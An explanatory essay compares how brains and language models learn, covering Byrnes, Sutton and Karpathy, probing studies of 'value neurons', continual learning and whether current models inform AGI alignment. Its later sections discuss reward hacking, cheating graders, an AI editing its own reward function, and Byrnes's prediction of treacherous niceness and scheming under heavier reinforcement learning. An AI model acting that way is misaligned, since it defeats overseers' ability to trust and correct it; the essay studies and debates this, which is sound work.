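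He attributes about 99 percent of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation, but the share depends heavily on how one counts. In his invented example, a network with random parameters has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1 percent, reinforcement learning from feedback to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30 percent. Pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95 percent of the improvement on that scale. But someone who needs the proof will care more about the rise from 0.1 to 30 percent, which makes success 300 times as likely and comes entirely from reinforcement learning.

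Byrnes also justifies his figure by arguing that reinforcement learning changes the parameters much less than pretraining does. Developers spend much of the computation for reinforcement learning on generating answers rather than updating the network. He therefore thinks this training mostly favours some pretrained habits over others, though he says that could change if developers do enough of it.

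### Squirrels, zebras and ghosts

Richard Sutton, who co-invented TD learning, also thinks brains and language models learn differently, and he concludes that language models are the wrong place to start. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says language models learn what a person did in a situation, whereas animals learn from the consequences of their actions. A baby waves its arms and moves its eyes without anyone showing it the correct movements. "Squirrels don't go to school," he says, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

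Patel, a podcaster, replied that children copy the sounds their mothers make. He also described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic seal hunting. Finding a seal, killing it and preparing the meat safely takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. Imitation is a large part of what separates people from squirrels, even if it is small compared with everything a brain does, and AI developers are trying to reproduce abilities that squirrels don't have.

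Sutton also says that language models have no goal, so nothing makes one response better than another. That describes pretraining better than the later stages, in which a model receives a reward for a correct answer. Patel pointed out that models trained this way had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. But text records many of those consequences. A repair forum, for example, contains both advice and reports of what happened when someone followed it.

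Andrej Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about animals as well as about AI. In Patel's interview with him a few weeks later, he pointed out that a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of being born. That ability comes from evolution, so an AI that learned everything from its own experience wouldn't be much like a zebra. Karpathy says developers are making "ghosts" instead of animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet. He would like researchers to make the ghosts somewhat more like animals over time.

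Karpathy also thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for movement and very little for solving problems. This seems to contradict Byrnes, who says reinforcement learning produces all competent human behaviour. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as reinforcement. A student can follow a proof without being rewarded for each line, but she needs some reason to open the book and keep going when it gets hard. If reward supplies only this motivation, brains and language models may acquire skills in more similar ways than Byrnes suggests, and differ mostly in where their motives come from.

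### A reward that stays outside

The steering subsystem, Byrnes's term for the hypothalamus and brainstem, stays connected to the rest of the brain for life. It keeps sending rewards and can directly make a person flinch or shiver. A language model has no such separate part. The program or reward model that grades its answers is outside it, and developers normally stop using that grader when training ends. A released model may behave as if it were being graded, but it usually receives no reward.

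The training signal is also much simpler than a brain's. A fruit fly's dopamine neurons send about 20 different signals, whereas under GRPO every token in an answer gets the same score. Developers can score an answer on several things, such as correctness, clarity and safety, but they usually add those scores together before changing the parameters. Language models also have no equivalent of hunger, which makes the same food more rewarding at some times than at others.

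A released model has no innate drives to keep producing new wants, as puberty does in people, or to restore old ones. By contrast, a person who has trained himself to ignore his loneliness will probably still feel lonely, and may eventually call a friend.

Despite these differences, brains and trained language models can have similar parts. Neuroscientists locate the brain's language network by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read meaningless strings. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) used tests of this kind on 18 language models and found units that mirror the brain networks for language, for thinking about other minds and for demanding tasks in general. A system that learned by imitation could therefore also contain something like a brain's estimate of reward.

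### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such an estimate. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron, although it isn't a cell and nobody designed it for a particular job. One of the main models they studied, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, has 3,584 positions in each layer's list.

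They suggest a reason why a network trained only to choose tokens might also estimate its chances of success. In an idealized case, a policy that balances high reward against keeping its choices varied satisfies

log π(a|s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / τ

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of the state as a whole and τ sets how varied the choices are. The probabilities of a good enough policy therefore contain information about value. Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as proof, since real language models are not optimal.

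To find the information, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the hidden state of one layer and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The language model first answered a large set of problems, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The probe then learned by the TD rule, which adjusts each prediction toward the next one and the last prediction toward the result. The language model stayed unchanged throughout.

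Next, they ranked the neurons by how strongly the probe relied on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input. They tested the reduced probe after the model had read a problem but before it had written anything. They measured the chance that the probe would give a higher score to a problem the model went on to solve than to one it went on to fail. Guessing would give 0.5. The result hardly changed as they removed neurons from the input, even when fewer than 1 percent were left. They called the remaining neurons value neurons, and found them in several model families and on tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions.

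The probe predicted success modestly well, with an average score of 0.67 across four models and two tests. Asking the model how confident it was scored 0.52, and using the length of the question scored 0.62. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons did on both tests. Once a model had finished its answer, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8.

### Silencing one neuron in a hundred

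A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer (about 36) to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model normally solved 75.2 percent of them.

| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Neurons chosen by Wanda silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
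| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Wanda, an existing method for finding the important parts of a network, chooses neurons without any reference to reward. Silencing the neurons it chose in layer 3 also did a lot of damage. Xu and colleagues trained another probe to predict the next token instead of success, and silencing the neurons that this probe relied on did no harm on average.

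Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 mainly damaged the model's reasoning. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0 to 52.8 percent. Its score rose from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons have something to do with reward. But a fault that slightly impaired every step would produce much the same pattern, because a calculation has many steps and a factual answer may need only a few words.

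Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might identify different neurons. The identified neurons may also overlap with those that have unusually large values, which a network can depend on for reasons unrelated to reward. In layer 2, silencing four other groups of neurons identified by earlier researchers, including ones with very large values, lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes it less likely that the overlap explains the results, but doesn't rule it out. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson, who ran a preregistered independent replication, for improving their understanding of the results, but they don't report what she found. They didn't study models with more than 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear right answer.

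### "Dopamine neurons" that nobody has seen teach

Xu and colleagues used a similar method to look for prediction errors. They divided each answer into paragraphs, and at every break they had the model finish the answer several times. They took the share of correct endings as the model's chance of success from that point. If 3 endings in 10 were correct before a paragraph and 8 in 10 after it, the TD error for the paragraph would be about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the hidden states, using only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

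Again, a small share of the neurons was enough, and Xu and colleagues called them dopamine neurons. One of them, number 1,517 in layer 5, became more active when the model found a key step and less active when it made a mistake. Overall, the probes' predictions matched the measured errors only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 would be perfect. The probes still improved results. Three models averaged 72.3 percent on MATH500 when the best layer's probe chose among four possible continuations at each break, compared with 66.1 percent when the choice was random.

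The name "dopamine neurons" implies a closer match to the brain than experiments have shown. In rats, an artificial burst of dopamine at the right moment causes learning. Nobody has shown that the corresponding neurons in a language model cause learning. The model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, so a signal that the answer is going well or badly can't change them. Reinforcement learning does change the parameters, but the developers' algorithm calculates the change from the grader's score, not from these neurons' signal. Xu and colleagues say that their terms describe similar roles in a computation and don't establish a biological correspondence.

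Learning to predict text, without reward, seems to be enough to produce much of the value neuron system. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, taking the top 1 percent of neurons in each. When the base model's set was combined with a trained version's, about 28 percent of the neurons were in both sets, compared with 0.5 percent expected by chance. Text prediction may produce these neurons because it is easier to guess how a solution will continue if you can tell whether it is going well.

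An internal error signal might still help a model learn within one conversation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) studied Llama 3 70B as it worked on reinforcement learning problems in its prompt, and found signs of TD learning inside it. This is closer to what dopamine does, because the errors could affect the model's later choices. But the model's parameters don't change, so it loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

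### Learning on the job

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability, which people have. Agents compensate by keeping notes, but AI researchers disagree about how much agents can achieve this way.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a language model with fixed parameters can't get very far in imitating how people learn over long periods. When someone studies a subject for months, the connections in her brain keep changing. To imitate her, the model would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary activity.

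He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The ideas build on one another: understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, which requires matrices. For each new token, a model passes information through its layers once, from first to last, so the number of layers limits how many ideas it can build on one another. A human student would find the same page easy after a few weeks, but it would stay as hard for the model as on the first reading.

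One reader answered that written reasoning removes this limit. The model can work out what a matrix is, write an explanation and build the next idea on it. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that are especially easy for it to use. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's notes would only add more of the same material. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought that larger ones might manage it and that an AI may not need to master a whole new subject to automate AI research.

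Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. As indirect support, he cited a view apparently common among mathematicians in March 2026, that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. That support weakened in October 2026, when an OpenAI model, according to Scott Aaronson, proved the Unique Games Conjecture by inventing a new kind of code. Still, inventing one construction in a familiar field is a smaller feat than learning an unfamiliar field from nothing.

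Other researchers are trying to make parameters change after training. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, which uses a second network to turn a document into a small set of adjustments to a language model. The adjustments approximate the effect of further training on the document but are ready almost immediately. A reader cited this to Byrnes as evidence that language models are catching up. He said it was a cool idea but not what he means by real continual learning, in which a system keeps building new understanding on top of what it has just worked out.

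Sutton is trying to build such a system without starting from a language model. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to make agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far too complicated for agents to learn in advance, so agents must keep revising what they know. Networks that keep learning tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, but Sutton considers this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable". He and Javed aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

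If either group succeeds, safety testing will become harder, because the system will keep changing after developers have tested and released it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has spent half a year building up a company. A supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without knowing much of what it has learned in that time. One advantage of continual learning is that the reward function can correct a bad action as soon as the AI has tried it. But this comes too late if the action can't be undone, as when an AI edits its own reward function. It also doesn't help with actions that the AI deliberately never tries, just as people may avoid a drug because they don't want to become addicted.

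### Are current models evidence about future AI?

The 2023 post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that worries about AGI were always about systems that, like people, can plan in private and pursue goals skilfully. On this view, if language models can't do that, their good behaviour shows only that they are a different kind of system. Studying them to learn about AGI would then be like studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a human.

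The post also claims that the limits on what language models can do are what make them safe. On this view, developers could make the models a thousand times larger without threatening humanity, but the models would never invent whole new scientific fields on their own. Researchers would then look for a way past these limits, and might still believe their systems were safe after finding one.

One reader agreed that the ordinary good behaviour of chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but thought "nearly no data" went too far, because researchers can deliberately build models with particular faults and study them. The reader also thought AIs no smarter than people could still transform the world, because they would be faster and cheaper. The post's writer conceded that the title might be overstated but kept the main point.

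The mathematical proofs of 2026 somewhat weaken this position. They go well beyond what the post led its readers to expect, although they are not new fields. If ability and danger have the same limit, models that can prove famous conjectures must be closer to the dangerous kind than the models of 2023 were, and experiments on them should be given more weight.

Byrnes discounts current models because he expects a different kind of AI to overtake them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he offers the human cortex as proof that such an AI is possible. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from a more intelligent species. He doesn't think language models will ever do the equivalent, however much reinforcement learning they receive. He guesses that the right algorithm could learn to think at human level and speed on something like one gaming graphics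 card.

The cortex proves that some physical system can do these things, but not that language models can't, and Byrnes says he won't argue for that part in the post. To explain why nobody has found the better algorithm despite decades of work, he compares the algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found either, despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, as Aaronson reported, Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's models. This supports Byrnes's point that a solution can go undiscovered for a long time, but Alpöge found this one with the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to fall short, which makes it easier to imagine language models finding the better algorithm too. Byrnes had considered that possibility and thought it unlikely, but said it might not matter much, because his main concern is what happens once somebody has the algorithm.

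People on the other side of this dispute, such as Quintin Pope in his later forecasts, trust evidence from working AI systems more than comparisons with nature, because an experimenter can change one thing, retrain the network and see what difference it makes. If developers build future AI by extending today's models, those results apply to it fairly directly.

If future AI works on different principles, however, using today's models to predict it is also an argument by analogy and has to meet the same conditions. Each finding has to be judged separately, because it applies to the new system only if its cause is also present there. The friendliness of chatbots probably fails this test for brain-like AGI, because it comes largely from imitating human text, which such a system wouldn't do. The CoinRun agents' mistake of running past the coin to the end of the level could easily recur in a brain-like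 system, because those agents learned from reward alone.

### If reinforcement learning takes a larger share

Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three parts: niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose, and behaviour that is incoherent or unpleasant. In his account, lasting niceness is much more common than the treacherous kind because of what people write. Training on human feedback removes most of the incoherent or unpleasant behaviour but can't distinguish between the two kinds of niceness, so the ratio between them stays the same. He expects training on checkable tasks to increase the treacherous share, because it selects for success by any means.

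He therefore predicts that models will lie and scheme more as more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. In his view, developers give up some trustworthiness for each gain in competence. Tests that are harder to cheat would reduce that loss, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it. If language models ever became superintelligent, he would expect them to have relied so heavily on selection for success that little of their original niceness was left.

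People who trust experiments on current models more than analogies don't have to expect this decline. Turner's account of credit assignment implies that the outcome depends on which thoughts come before the reward. More reinforcement learning on tests that a model can cheat should make the model's behaviour worse, while the same amount of training with careful grading might strengthen honest work. The evidence so far is compatible with both views. OpenAI's o3 became more sensitive to its grader during training, as Byrnes would expect. But when Anthropic researchers gave a model permission to cheat, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, even though the model cheated and earned its rewards as before.

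Sutton and Karpathy disagree about how more reinforcement learning would affect AI systems' abilities. Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that start with human knowledge, because researchers who start with human knowledge tend to keep relying on it. Karpathy recalls the opposite problem with the agents he worked on in his early years at OpenAI, which used a keyboard and mouse. They almost never stumbled on a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. He thinks such agents work now because developers train a language model first.

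If reinforcement learning made up a larger share of their training, language models would also be better evidence about the AI that Byrnes fears. Their behaviour would come less from imitation and more from reward, which would remove one of his main reasons for treating them as a different case. He would have to give more weight to how they behaved, whether they turned out ruthless or stayed kind.
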